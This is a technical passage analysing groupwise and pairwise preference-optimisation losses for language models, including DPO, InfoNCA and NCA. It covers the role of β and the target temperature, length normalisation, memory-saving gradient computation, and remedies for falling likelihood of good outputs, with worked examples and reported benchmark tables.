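2. The groups in the task each contain a draw from the optimal policy, which nobody can sample from yet. But the probability of a group in the task equals its probability under the reference model alone, multiplied by the average of π⋆(yᵢ|x) / π_ref(yᵢ|x) over its candidates. One can therefore draw all K candidates from the reference model and give the term −log pᵢ a weight of exp(rᵢ/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/α) over the reference model's outputs.
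3. Z(x) is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate it by the average of exp(r/α) over the group itself. The weight then becomes K · qᵢ, and dropping the constant K leaves the cross-entropy of q and p.

Their theorem covers the loss in step 2, before the estimate of Z(x). With unlimited model capacity and data, and for any K above one and any positive α, the loss is lowest when the softmax inputs equal the rewards divided by α, plus a constant for each prompt. With β in the formula, this means

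βΔ(y) = r(x, y)/α + C(x)

and so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / (αβ))

This is the optimum of the objective behind DPO, with αβ as the penalty coefficient. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for β = 1, where the coefficient is α, and add β only when they write the practical loss. In groupwise DPO, α is the group's standard deviation. With Choi and colleagues' β of 0.5, the coefficient in the worked example would be 0.5 × 0.187, or about 0.09.

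### How far the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that the candidates come from the reference model. Choi and colleagues nearly meet this assumption, since they sample from the starting model and use a frozen copy of it as the reference. But their temperature and top-p settings change the distribution, and so does discarding malformed outputs. Chen and colleagues' own experiments depart further from the assumption because they use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which various language models wrote the four responses to each prompt.

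This departure does little harm if the model has unlimited capacity. One set of log-ratios can then match the target in every group, so the optimum does not depend on how often each group appears, as long as every output has some chance of appearing. The same argument applies to the estimate of Z(x) in step 3, which gives each group the same total weight, whereas the exact formula gives more weight to groups with high-scoring outputs.

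Both points matter because a real model has limited capacity and must trade some groups off against others. Choi and colleagues train only small adapter matrices, a technique called LoRA, and leave the model's original weights unchanged. Their data are also limited to eight candidates for each of 500 users. The loss fixes the relative log-ratios of those candidates, but how the policy treats other responses depends on how the training generalises.

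Standardising the rewards within each group breaks another condition of the theorem, that all groups with the same prompt share one α. Suppose the pool of eight also contains candidates with scores of 0.75 and 0.65. In the original group, the target gives the candidate with 0.80 1.7 times the share of the candidate with 0.70. In a group with scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the standard deviation is only 0.056, and the target ratio for the same two candidates is 6.0. No policy can satisfy both targets, so training on both groups leads to a compromise. Standardising once over the whole pool would give each prompt a single α and remove the conflict.

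The theorem thus supports the form of the loss more than it supports the exact method. It shows that cross-entropy with a softmax target has the correct minimum under ideal conditions, but not that a model trained this way on a few thousand outputs will do better than one trained on pairs.

### Two candidates

Pairwise DPO is a special case of this loss. Suppose that a group has two candidates and the first scores higher. As α approaches zero, the softmax of the rewards puts all its weight on the higher score, so q becomes 1 and 0. Only one term of the cross-entropy remains:

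loss = −log [exp(βΔ₁) / (exp(βΔ₁) + exp(βΔ₂))]

This is the Bradley–Terry fraction with βΔ in place of the rewards, so the loss is that of pairwise DPO:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · [Δ₁ − Δ₂])

The gradients also match. For the preferred output, β(p₁ − q₁) becomes −β(1 − sigmoid(β · [Δ₁ − Δ₂])), whose magnitude is β times the weight in the pairwise gradient.

With a positive α, the target for two candidates is s and 1 − s, where s = sigmoid((r₁ − r₂)/α). The loss then has two terms:

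loss = −s · log sigmoid(β · [Δ₁ − Δ₂]) − (1 − s) · log sigmoid(β · [Δ₂ − Δ₁])

This is DPO with smoothed labels, which treats the stated preference as right with probability s and wrong with probability 1 − s. The loss has its minimum at a finite gap, where β(Δ₁ − Δ₂) equals (r₁ − r₂)/α. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same s for every pair, and so does groupwise DPO with standardised rewards, where s is always 0.88. InfoNCA with a fixed α uses a larger s when the scores are further apart. At α = 0.1, scores of 0.80 and 0.30 give an s of 0.99, while scores of 0.80 and 0.70 give 0.73.

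At α = 1, s is the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the first output. The smoothed loss then equals the average pairwise DPO loss over many judges' votes, so the scores replace the repeated votes that the original derivation assumes. Likewise, if many judges each picked a favourite from a larger group with probabilities q, the average of −log p over their picks would be the groupwise loss.

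With more than two candidates, the limit as α approaches zero differs from pairwise DPO. The best candidate gets a target of 1 and all the others get 0, so the loss pushes even a close second down. Chen and colleagues' defaults are near this limit. With α = 0.01 and scores out of 10, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another gets a target share about 22,000 times as large. Groupwise DPO cannot get this close to a hard label because standardising the rewards caps the top share.

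### Long and short outputs

An output's log-probability and log-ratio are both sums over its tokens. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in two candidates, one with 100 tokens and one with 600. Their log-ratios are 1 and 6. With β = 0.5, the longer candidate's predicted share is about 12 times that of the shorter one, although the policy has changed by the same amount per token. If the two have equal scores, the loss will push the longer one down only because it is longer. The longer candidate also has more influence on the parameters, because its gradient is a sum of six times as many terms.

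Length normalisation divides each candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens. Both candidates above then have a log-ratio of 0.01 and equal predicted shares. Each token in the longer candidate carries one-sixth as much weight as a token in the shorter one. Choi and colleagues average over tokens in this way. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares several losses for groups of outputs and also uses this average to reduce length bias.

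Averaging also changes the scale of β. On a 500-token output, a β of 0.5 applied to the average is equivalent to a β of 0.001 applied to the sum. Chen and colleagues' default is 0.01 on sums. Leng and colleagues use values from 2 to 15 on averages, equivalent to 0.004 to 0.03 on sums at that length. Values of β from different papers therefore can't be meaningfully compared without knowing whether each paper uses sums or averages.

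With length normalisation, the policy for which p matches q is no longer the optimum of the original objective. The average log-ratio now equals (r/α + C)/β, so the total log-ratio is that amount multiplied by the output's length. The policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on length as well as reward. Among outputs with equally high scores, it can raise the probability of a long one much more than that of a short one. Choi and colleagues' version departs from the theorem here too, but it keeps long candidates from dominating the updates.

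### Computing the loss with less memory

To compute a gradient, a training program runs the model forwards on a text and keeps the intermediate results, called activations, until it has worked backwards through them. In ordinary supervised training, it can process one text at a time, adding each gradient to a running total and freeing the memory before starting the next. The groupwise loss seems to rule this out, because the weight on candidate 1 is p₁ − q₁, and p₁ depends on the log-ratios of all the candidates. The obvious implementation therefore runs all the candidates forwards together and holds their activations until it has computed the loss, so memory use grows with the size of the group. In Choi and colleagues' setting, where a prompt and its output can take up 30,720 tokens, four candidates could require activations for almost 123,000 tokens.

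Leng and colleagues avoid this by splitting the gradient into two factors. By the chain rule, candidate i's contribution is the derivative of the loss with respect to βΔᵢ, multiplied by the gradient of βΔᵢ itself. Only the derivative depends on the other candidates, and it is a single number. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy on all the candidates without storing activations, and keep only the log-probabilities.
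2. Use these and the reference model's log-probabilities to compute one coefficient cᵢ for each candidate, and treat it as a constant from then on.
3. Run the policy on each candidate again, this time storing activations, compute the gradient of cᵢ · βΔᵢ, and free the memory before going on to the next candidate.
4. Add up the gradients and update the model once.

They work out the coefficients for losses that divide the group into good and bad outputs and ignore the scores within each half. The coefficient for the softmax-target loss follows from the gradient above:

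cᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

If a batch contains several groups, each coefficient is divided by the number of groups. Length normalisation changes the formula only by making Δᵢ an average over tokens, both in p and in step 3. Choi and colleagues' penalty on the log-ratios needs no coefficient from step 1, because it is a sum of separate terms for each candidate.

The coefficients also make the losses easy to compare. The table gives them for the worked example at the start of training. For losses that require a good half, these are candidates 1 and 2. A negative coefficient means that training raises the candidate's probability.

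| Loss | Candidate 1 (0.80) | Candidate 2 (0.70) | Candidate 3 (0.60) | Candidate 4 (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupwise DPO | −0.250 | −0.043 | +0.078 | +0.215 |
| InfoNCA as α approaches zero | −0.750 | +0.250 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
| Pairwise DPO, best against worst | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | +0.500 |
| All-Pairs, Margin and MPO | −0.250 | −0.250 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
| Softmax | −0.333 | −0.333 | +0.333 | +0.333 |

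All-Pairs averages the pairwise DPO loss over every pair of good and bad outputs. Margin compares the average log-ratios of the two halves. MPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues in its unweighted form, maximises the good half's total share of p. The loss that Leng and colleagues call Softmax compares each good output with all the bad ones together, using a softmax over log-ratios, not scores. All four push candidates 2 and 3 in opposite directions with equal force, although their scores differ by only 0.10. They also treat candidate 3 exactly like candidate 4, which scores 0.30 lower. Groupwise DPO gives small coefficients to candidates 2 and 3 and its largest coefficients to the best and worst outputs.

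The quantity in step 3, the sum of all the terms cᵢ · βΔᵢ, has the same gradient as the original loss only at the current parameters, so the program must recompute the coefficients after every update. Its value does not measure progress, and it starts at zero because all the log-ratios are zero. Leng and colleagues also note that optimisers which use second derivatives may behave differently with it, although common ones such as AdamW use only the gradient. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, must switch off the same parts in both passes. Otherwise, the coefficients belong to a slightly different model from the one that receives the gradient. This would apply to Choi and colleagues, who use a dropout rate of 0.05 in their adapters.

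Leng and colleagues measured memory and time on a single Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory, using the All-Pairs loss with Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They compared their procedure with processing the whole group at once and with training on each pair in turn:

| Implementation | Memory as the group grows | Model passes as the group grows | Measured time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group at once | Rises quickly, and often runs out with large groups or long outputs | In proportion to group size | Shortest |
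| One pair at a time | Roughly constant | In proportion to the square of group size | Much the longest |
| Coefficients first, then one output at a time | Low and almost constant | In proportion to group size | Modestly longer than the whole group at once |

For a group of 16 outputs split into equal halves, training on each pair means processing 64 pairs, or 128 outputs, while the other two implementations train on 16. Leng and colleagues' procedure takes longer because it adds a forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, and their runs also repeated the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory, so the added pass should lengthen a step by about a quarter. The procedure's lower memory use made their main experiments possible, because groups of 16 with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens did not fit in memory when they processed the whole group at once.

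These measurements should also hold for groupwise DPO, because running the model takes almost all the compute and both losses require the same model runs. However, groupwise DPO cannot be trained on one pair at a time, because the softmax-target loss is not a sum over pairs.

Leng and colleagues also checked that the two-pass procedure gives the same gradient as the direct one. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, for ten steps on random tokens, with groups of two, four and eight, and compared the first-step gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The lowest value across four losses, two optimisers and two learning rates was 0.96, and most were above 0.98. The two gradients are mathematically identical, so Leng and colleagues attribute the measured difference to 16-bit arithmetic and the order of operations. The difference did not grow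 steadily with group size. Repeating the check in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether rounding accounts for all of it.

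## How the sharpness parameter works

For any given set of log-ratios, a larger β makes the predicted distribution p sharper. But if training runs until the loss reaches its minimum, a larger β produces a policy that has weaker preferences and stays closer to the reference model. Choi and colleagues write that β "controls the sharpness of preference amplification", which suggests the opposite effect on the policy.

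### Two opposite effects

Both effects come from the same multiplication. β converts log-ratios into the units of the standardised rewards. When β is large, a small change in the log-ratios already counts as a strong preference, so the policy has to change only a little before p matches the target. At the minimum, βΔ equals the standardised reward plus a constant, and so

Δ = standardised reward / β + constant

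The rewards in the worked example are 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, which puts the best and worst candidates 2.67 standard deviations apart. The second column of the table gives the predicted distribution at several values of β for a policy with log-ratios of 1.0, 0.4, −0.2 and −2.0, as in the earlier gradient table. The other columns describe the policy at the minimum of the loss. The last column gives the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of writing the best candidate rather than the worst.

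| β | p for log-ratios of 1.0, 0.4, −0.2, −2.0 | Gap in Δ between best and worst at the minimum | Change in the odds of best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.25, 0.21 | 26.7 | × 400 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.29, 0.22, 0.09 | 5.3 | × 210 |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.16, 0.03 | 2.7 | × 14 |
| 2 | 0.72, 0.22, 0.07, 0.00 | 1.3 | × 4 |

The policy in the second column has a gap of 3.0 between its best and worst candidates. With β = 1, this is slightly larger than the gap that minimises the loss, so further training would reduce it. With β = 0.1, it is only about a ninth of the gap that minimises the loss.

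*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a similar result for a loss on pairs. The loss raises the policy's probabilities to an adjustable power k, which amounts to multiplying the log-probabilities by k:

loss = −(1/k) · log [π(preferred)^k / (π(preferred)^k + π(rejected)^k)]

The loss has only one minimum, the softmax of r/k, where r is the reward and k is the sharpness exponent. A larger k makes each comparison sharper but spreads the final model's probability more evenly across outputs. As k approaches zero, the final model produces only the output with the highest reward. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the data cover every pair of outputs, and that the model can set the probability of each output independently. The reference model enters through a separate KL penalty rather than through this formula, and the method estimates that penalty from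 the policy's own samples.

The factor 1/k in front of the logarithm cancels the factor k that the exponent introduces into the gradient, so the exponent can move the minimum without also scaling the gradient. In groupwise DPO, dividing the loss by β would have the same effect and leave a gradient of p − q. The usual loss is not divided by β, so its gradient is β(p − q), and β affects both the size of the updates and the minimum they move toward.

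### The target temperature

For raw rewards, as derived earlier, the loss is at its minimum when Δ equals r/(αβ) plus a constant, so the minimum depends on β only through its product with the target temperature α. Halving α and doubling β therefore leaves the final policy unchanged, at least for a model with unlimited capacity, but changes the path training takes to reach it. The table shows three settings with αβ = 0.1 on the raw rewards of the worked example. The last column gives the gradient with respect to the best candidate's log-ratio at the start of training.

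| α | β | Target q | Gap in Δ between best and worst at the minimum | First gradient for the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.25, 0.18 | 5 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.09, 0.00 | 5 | −0.41 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 5 | −7.5 |

The first gradients differ by a factor of 1,500. The targets also differ, because α alone determines how close q comes to putting all its weight on the best candidate. At α = 0.01, the target gives the second-best candidate a share of 0.00005. Training therefore starts by pushing that candidate down as hard as the worst one, although its log-ratio should be 4 higher at the minimum. The relative sizes of shares like 0.00005 and 0.000000002 still encode the score gaps, but shares this small contribute almost nothing to the loss, so only an extremely long and precise run could recover the gaps. In practice, a very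 small α discards them, whatever the value of β.

Standardising sets α to the group's standard deviation, so β is the only one of the two parameters left to choose in groupwise DPO. Changing β does not affect how one-hot the target is.

### Runs that stop before the minimum

These statements about the final policy assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. To estimate how long that could take, suppose each log-ratio were a free parameter adjusted by plain gradient descent. Each step would change Δ by the learning rate times β(q − p). With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the first steps would be ten times smaller and the minimum would be ten times further away, so reaching it would take roughly a hundred times as many steps.

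If both runs stop well before their minima, the one with β = 1 has therefore moved further from the reference model, although it would end up closer in a long enough run. In a short run, lowering β to let the policy move more freely could make it move less.

Most language-model training uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect on the steps. At the start, p is uniform for every β, so β only multiplies the gradient by a constant. Runs with different values of β therefore begin with nearly the same updates and separate only later. As the log-ratios grow, a larger β brings p close to the target sooner, and the gradient shrinks sooner. A run that ends before the gradient starts to shrink will give much the same result for a wide range of β.

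The cancellation is incomplete if the loss has other terms. A supervised term or a penalty on the log-ratios keeps its weight when β changes, so a smaller β gives it more influence over the direction of the updates.

The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy can move, and β determines how far the loss would eventually move it. The policy's actual movement depends on whichever limit is tighter. A value of β that works well for 1,000 steps may therefore be too small for 10,000, and a sweep over β at a fixed learning rate shows its effect only for runs of the length tested.

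### The InfoNCA sweep

Chen and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.0003 to 1, and five values of α (0.01, 0.1, 0.33, 1 and 3.33). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one pass over UltraFeedback, about 2,000 steps at a batch size of 32, and scored the results on MT-Bench. InfoNCA's scores were more sensitive to β than to α. Their default for both is 0.01. In a related search, they found that pairwise DPO could fail badly when the policy moved too far from its starting point, and that it sometimes collapsed at particular settings.

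The default α makes the target nearly one-hot, since the published code divides GPT-4's ratings of the UltraFeedback responses, which run from 0 to 10, by α without rescaling them. For four responses rated 8, 7, 6 and 3 (the worked example's scores multiplied by ten), the best one's target share is above 0.9999 at α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, 0.95 at 0.33, 0.66 at 1 and 0.40 at 3.33. Even if the ratings had been on a scale from 0 to 1, the default would still give the best response a share above 0.9999.

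α mattered less than β partly because two of its five values produce practically the same target, and its range spans a factor of 333, against 3,333 for β. Another reason is that the runs could not have come near the minimum at the default setting. With αβ = 0.0001, a difference of one rating point requires a gap of 10,000 between two log-ratios. For a pair of 500-token responses, that could mean making every token of the worse one about 500 million times less likely. At the minimum, a tenfold change in α would have exactly the same effect as a tenfold change in β, but runs that stop long before it need not show that symmetry.

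The sweep is good evidence that β needs tuning for a run of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that the target's softness doesn't matter, because the default is at the hard end of the range and the comparison covers only one pass over the data.

### The GroupDPO sweep

Leng and colleagues used β values of 2, 5, 10 and 15. These can't be compared directly with the 0.1 in the pairwise example, because they multiply the log-ratio averaged over tokens, while the 0.1 multiplies the sum. The conversion depends on the length of the output. A β of 15 on the average is equivalent to 0.15 on the sum for an output of 100 tokens, and to 0.015 for one of 1,000.

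Their losses have no target temperature, so their sweep isolates the effect of β better than Chen and colleagues' sweep does. Every run used a learning rate of 0.000001 and lasted 1,139 steps. The table gives the average over all benchmarks at the last step. Each group had eight good and eight bad outputs, while pairwise DPO used one random pair.

| Loss | Olmo 3 7B, β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 | Gemma 3 4B, β = 2 | β = 10 |
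|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 48.3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| All-Pairs | 52.0 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 44.8 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| Softmax | 50.0 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| Margin | 47.8 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

On Olmo, the choice of β matters more than the choice of loss. All-Pairs scores seven points lower at β = 15 than at β = 2, while the four group losses are within about four points of one another at β = 2. Comparing All-Pairs with Margin at only one β would be misleading, because Margin is far better at β = 15 but worse at β = 2.

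The decline fits the idea that a larger β makes preference learning stop sooner. In pairwise DPO and All-Pairs, the weight on a pair's gradient drops to a tenth of its initial value once β times the gap in log-ratios reaches about 2.9. That takes a gap of 1.5 per token at β = 2 but only 0.2 at β = 15. At the larger value, the preference loss soon has little effect, leaving mainly the supervised term that Leng and colleagues add with a fixed weight of 1. The mathematics scores also fit this explanation. All-Pairs averages 52.2 on them at β = 2 and 40.7 at β = 15, close to the 39.7 that the model reached by supervised training on the good outputs alone. It is unclear why Margin behaves differently.

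Gemma shows the opposite trend, with all five losses doing slightly better at β = 10 than at β = 2, possibly because this smaller model deteriorates when it moves far from its starting point and a larger β keeps it closer. In its Softmax runs, the better β depended on the number of training steps. After 200 steps, β = 5 was ahead, with an average of 32.8 against 31.5 for β = 15. By the end of training, at step 1,139, the average for β = 5 had fallen to 28.2, while the average for β = 15 had hardly changed, at 31.1.

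### A sweep of the target temperature alone

In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) varied the temperature of a target that uses standardised scores, as the target in groupwise DPO does. The method is related to groupwise DPO, but it is on-policy and has no β. In the test, a small transformer learned to reverse ten-symbol sequences, with eight candidates at a time and ten runs for each temperature. The second column below shows how each temperature would affect the target in the worked example.

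| Temperature | Target for the worked example | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.01, 0.00 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.08, 0.00 | 67 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.17, 0.03 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.29, 0.22, 0.10 | 141 |
| 4 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.24, 0.16 | 260 |

All five temperature settings ended with an error of 1% or less. Kaddour concludes that the method is robust to the temperature and that standardising largely removes the need to tune it. Speed depended more on the temperature. The slowest setting took almost four times as many steps as the fastest, and the default of 1 took 43% more steps than 0.5.

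The result carries over to groupwise DPO only in part. Kaddour's method rebuilds the target around the current policy each time it draws new candidates, so the temperature determines how far each round moves the policy, and a soft target takes more rounds to reach the same final policy. In offline groupwise DPO, the reference model stays fixed, so the temperature helps determine the final policy. The result also comes from a task of reversing sequences, where each answer is either right or wrong, so a sharp target cannot mislead the policy. With a noisy judge, a temperature of 0.25 would put 88% of the target probability on a candidate that might have ranked first by luck.

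### The value behind the persona models

Choi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for all four base models and all three datasets. They tested removing parts of the reward and varying the number of training users, but they did not vary β. Their results therefore show that 0.5 can work, but not how much better or worse 0.1 or 5 would have been.

Because log-probabilities are averaged over tokens, 0.5 is a very small value for the sharpness parameter, a quarter of the smallest in Leng and colleagues' sweep. Reaching the minimum in the worked example would require the average log-ratios of the best and worst candidates to differ by 5.3 per token. Little of that could come from the best candidate, because its log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the reference model gives its tokens a typical probability of 60%, its average log-ratio can rise by at most 0.5. The worst candidate would have to supply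 the other 4.8, making each of its tokens about 125 times less likely. A model changed that much would probably no longer write usable text.

The runs almost certainly ended well before that. The checkpoints that scored best on the validation users came after 600 to 1,600 steps, at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. If each of the 500 training users supplied one example, the planned 30 passes at a batch size of 1 would have taken 15,000 steps, and the learning rate would have risen to its full value over the first 750. Two of the nine selected checkpoints would then come from this warm-up phase.

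Early in training, p may therefore hardly change. Suppose the average log-ratios are +0.1 for the best candidate, −0.3 for the worst, and zero for the other two. For outputs of 500 tokens, the total log-ratios of the best and worst are then +50 and −150, which are large changes. Yet with β = 0.5, the predicted shares would be 0.27, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, still close to the initial 0.25 each, so the weights p − q would be almost the same as at the first step.

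*Soft Preference Optimization* works out the corresponding limit for pairs. As the exponent approaches zero, the loss becomes a straight line in the log-probabilities, with a constant push that never fades. For groupwise DPO, dividing the loss by β and letting β approach zero gives

loss/β → Σᵢ (1/G − qᵢ) · Δᵢ + a constant

In this regime, training raises the probability of candidates whose target share is above average and lowers the probability of the rest, with fixed weights and no built-in stopping point. β then mostly just scales the loss, and AdamW largely cancels that scaling. If Choi and colleagues' runs stayed in this regime, the graded target affected their models through these weights, and the length of training determined the strength of the effect more than β did. Repeating a run with several values of β and recording the log-ratios would show whether the runs stayed in this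 regime.

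## Keeping the probability of good outputs from falling

The groupwise loss compares the candidates in a group only with one another. Adding the same number c to all their log-ratios multiplies every exponential in the predicted distribution by exp(βc):

exp(β(Δᵢ + c)) / Σⱼ exp(β(Δⱼ + c)) = exp(βc) · exp(βΔᵢ) / (exp(βc) · Σⱼ exp(βΔⱼ)) = pᵢ

Multiplying every candidate's probability by the same factor changes neither p nor the loss, because the factor cancels. At the minimum, each log-ratio equals the standardised reward divided by β, plus a constant that the loss does not determine. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while every candidate, including the best, becomes less likely.

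### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose the reference model writes each of the four candidates in the worked example 2% of the time and something else the other 92%. The table shows two policies that minimise the loss at β = 0.5, using whole-output probabilities without length normalisation.

| | Candidate 1 (0.80) | Candidate 2 (0.70) | Candidate 3 (0.60) | Candidate 4 (0.30) | All other outputs |
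|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| Policy with a constant of 0 | 17.0% | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.08% | 75.1% |
| Policy with a constant of −3 | 0.84% | 0.29% | 0.10% | 0.004% | 98.8% |

Both policies match the target exactly and have a loss of 1.125. The second policy produces the best candidate less than half as often as the reference model does. Almost all its outputs are unscored, so their quality is unknown.

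The theorem behind InfoNCA rules out this fall in probability by assuming that every possible output can appear in a group. The same constant then applies to all outputs, and it can take only one value because the probabilities must add up to one. But with eight candidates per prompt, any probability the candidates lose can go to outputs outside the pool.

Some loss of probability is normal. The average log-ratio over outputs drawn from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. A typical candidate therefore becomes less likely even under the optimal policy. But the optimal policy does not lower the probability of the highest-scoring possible output, so a fall in the best candidate's probability is more worrying.

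Shift invariance allows the probability of good outputs to fall but does not cause the fall. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point to forgetting as a cause. A fine-tuned model initially gives sensible answers far more probability than meaningless text, and later updates tend to erode this advantage. Once the gap between two outputs is wide enough, the loss no longer pushes the model to restore the lost probability. They also cite other explanations, including one based on the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two outputs.

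In one DPO run on Mistral-7B, the log-ratios of preferred outputs rose at first and then fell steadily. In another run, on Pythia-6.9B with a dialogue dataset, the model's answers grew much longer during training while their win rate dropped. Guo and colleagues interpret the growing length as a sign that probability moved to outputs unlike the training examples. This is plausible, but the run does not rule out other causes of long answers.

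### A penalty on the log-ratios

Choi and colleagues add this term to the groupwise loss:

λ · (1/G) · Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

They write the average as an estimate of the KL divergence, but also call it a "simple deviation penalty", which is more accurate. A KL divergence averages signed log-ratios over outputs drawn from the current policy, whereas the penalty averages absolute log-ratios over candidates drawn from the starting model. If the policy begins to write something new, an estimate of the true KL divergence would include it, but the penalty changes only if the old candidates' probabilities change.

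The penalty does remove most of the freedom to shift. It pushes every non-zero log-ratio towards zero with the same force, λ/G. Setting this against the gradient of the groupwise loss gives, at the minimum,

pᵢ = qᵢ − λ · sign(Δᵢ) / (Gβ)

Since p and q both sum to one, there must be as many log-ratios above zero as below, though a candidate whose log-ratio is exactly zero can make up any difference. The penalty therefore keeps the group's median log-ratio near zero. In the worked example, with a very small λ, the constant can lie anywhere between −1.07 and 0, and the best candidate always gains probability.

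The same formula shows the penalty's drawback, which is that it narrows the gap between the best and worst log-ratios. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the predicted share of each of the top two candidates by 0.05 and raises that of each of the bottom two by the same amount. The predicted distribution settles at 0.450, 0.243, 0.222 and 0.085, and the gap shrinks from 5.3 to 3.3. If λ is above about 0.5, all four log-ratios stay at zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A penalty on the square of the group's average log-ratio would avoid this, because it could reach zero without changing any of the gaps.

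The penalty's force also does not grow with distance. As argued in the previous section, the predicted distribution may hardly have moved in Choi and colleagues' runs. If so, the groupwise loss also pushed each candidate with nearly constant force, and the penalty would have held the weakly pushed candidates at zero and slowed the others without stopping them.

The penalty adds almost no computation, since training already needs every log-ratio. Choi and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

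### NCA

A more thorough remedy is to judge each candidate's log-ratio separately. Chen and colleagues proposed noise contrastive alignment (NCA) alongside InfoNCA for this purpose. NCA's task is to guess whether a single output, rather than a whole group as in InfoNCA, came from the optimal policy or the reference model, when both are equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the optimal policy is π⋆ / (π⋆ + π_ref). Replacing the optimal policy with the current one turns this into sigmoid(Δ). No other output appears in the formula, so a common shift no longer cancels. With β included, the loss for a group is

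loss = −Σᵢ [qᵢ · log sigmoid(βΔᵢ) + (1/G) · log sigmoid(−βΔᵢ)]

The first term raises each candidate's probability in proportion to its target share, and the second lowers every candidate's with equal weight. They balance at

βΔᵢ = log(G · qᵢ)

At the minimum of the NCA loss, a candidate with an average target share, 1/G, keeps its original probability. Candidates with larger shares gain probability and those with smaller shares lose it, so the best candidate never ends up less likely than it started. In the worked example with β = 0.5, the four log-ratios are 1.39, 0.32, −0.75 and −3.96. The gaps between them are the same as under the groupwise loss, but NCA sets the constant to −0.75.

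At the start of training, NCA's gradient is exactly half that of the groupwise loss, so both initially push the model in the same direction. They differ most when all the candidates have become much less likely. The groupwise loss would still depend only on the gaps between the candidates, whereas NCA would raise the probability of all four, pushing hardest on the best. NCA also needs less memory, because each candidate's gradient depends only on its own log-ratio and its precomputed target share. A program can therefore process the candidates one at a time without the extra forward pass that the groupwise loss needs.

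The fixed level is fully consistent only when β = 1, the case Chen and colleagues prove. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios above would multiply the four candidates' probabilities by 4.0, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.02, or 1.47 on average. If the group were representative of all outputs, the policy's probabilities would then add up to 1.47 instead of 1. With only a few candidates per prompt, the probabilities of other outputs can fall enough to keep the total at 1, so the conflict may not show up during training.

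The likelihood curves behave as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues found that preferred outputs became less likely under DPO and InfoNCA and more likely under NCA, with both pairs and scored groups. They then compared DPO and NCA on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, using two models from 2023:

| Test | Mistral-7B: before | DPO | NCA | Mixtral-8×7B: before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
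| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Average of all eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO harmed the larger model's performance, while NCA did not. On the smaller model, almost all of NCA's lead came from three sets of school-level word problems, and its programming score fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fall in the preferred output's probability does the most harm in reasoning tasks because that output is often the correct answer. The comparison used only β = 0.1 for both methods, so better tuning might have prevented some of DPO's losses.

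The benefit was less clear with graded scores on general instructions. Trained on all four rated responses per prompt in UltraFeedback, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench and 90.3 on AlpacaEval, against 7.63 and 92.4 for InfoNCA. When people compared each method's answers with DPO's, they preferred NCA's 59.4% of the time and InfoNCA's 56.9%. A model can evidently perform well in chat even if the likelihood of good responses falls during training, at least when training makes only one pass over the data.

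### A likelihood term on good outputs

The most familiar remedy is to add some ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of outputs that the developer considers good:

−λ · (average over good outputs of log π(y|x) / number of tokens in y)

This term opposes a downward shift common to all outputs. Unlike NCA, it has no set stopping level, so it keeps pushing up the probability of the good outputs until that probability is close to one. The balance between this push and the downward shift depends on λ and on the length of the run.

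Leng and colleagues used λ = 1 and found the term critical in their comparison of group losses. The table gives Olmo 3 7B's average over all benchmarks at β = 2, using the checkpoint with the best maths results. The model scored 39.0 before training.

| Loss | Without the term, best checkpoint | Without the term, last step | With the term, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
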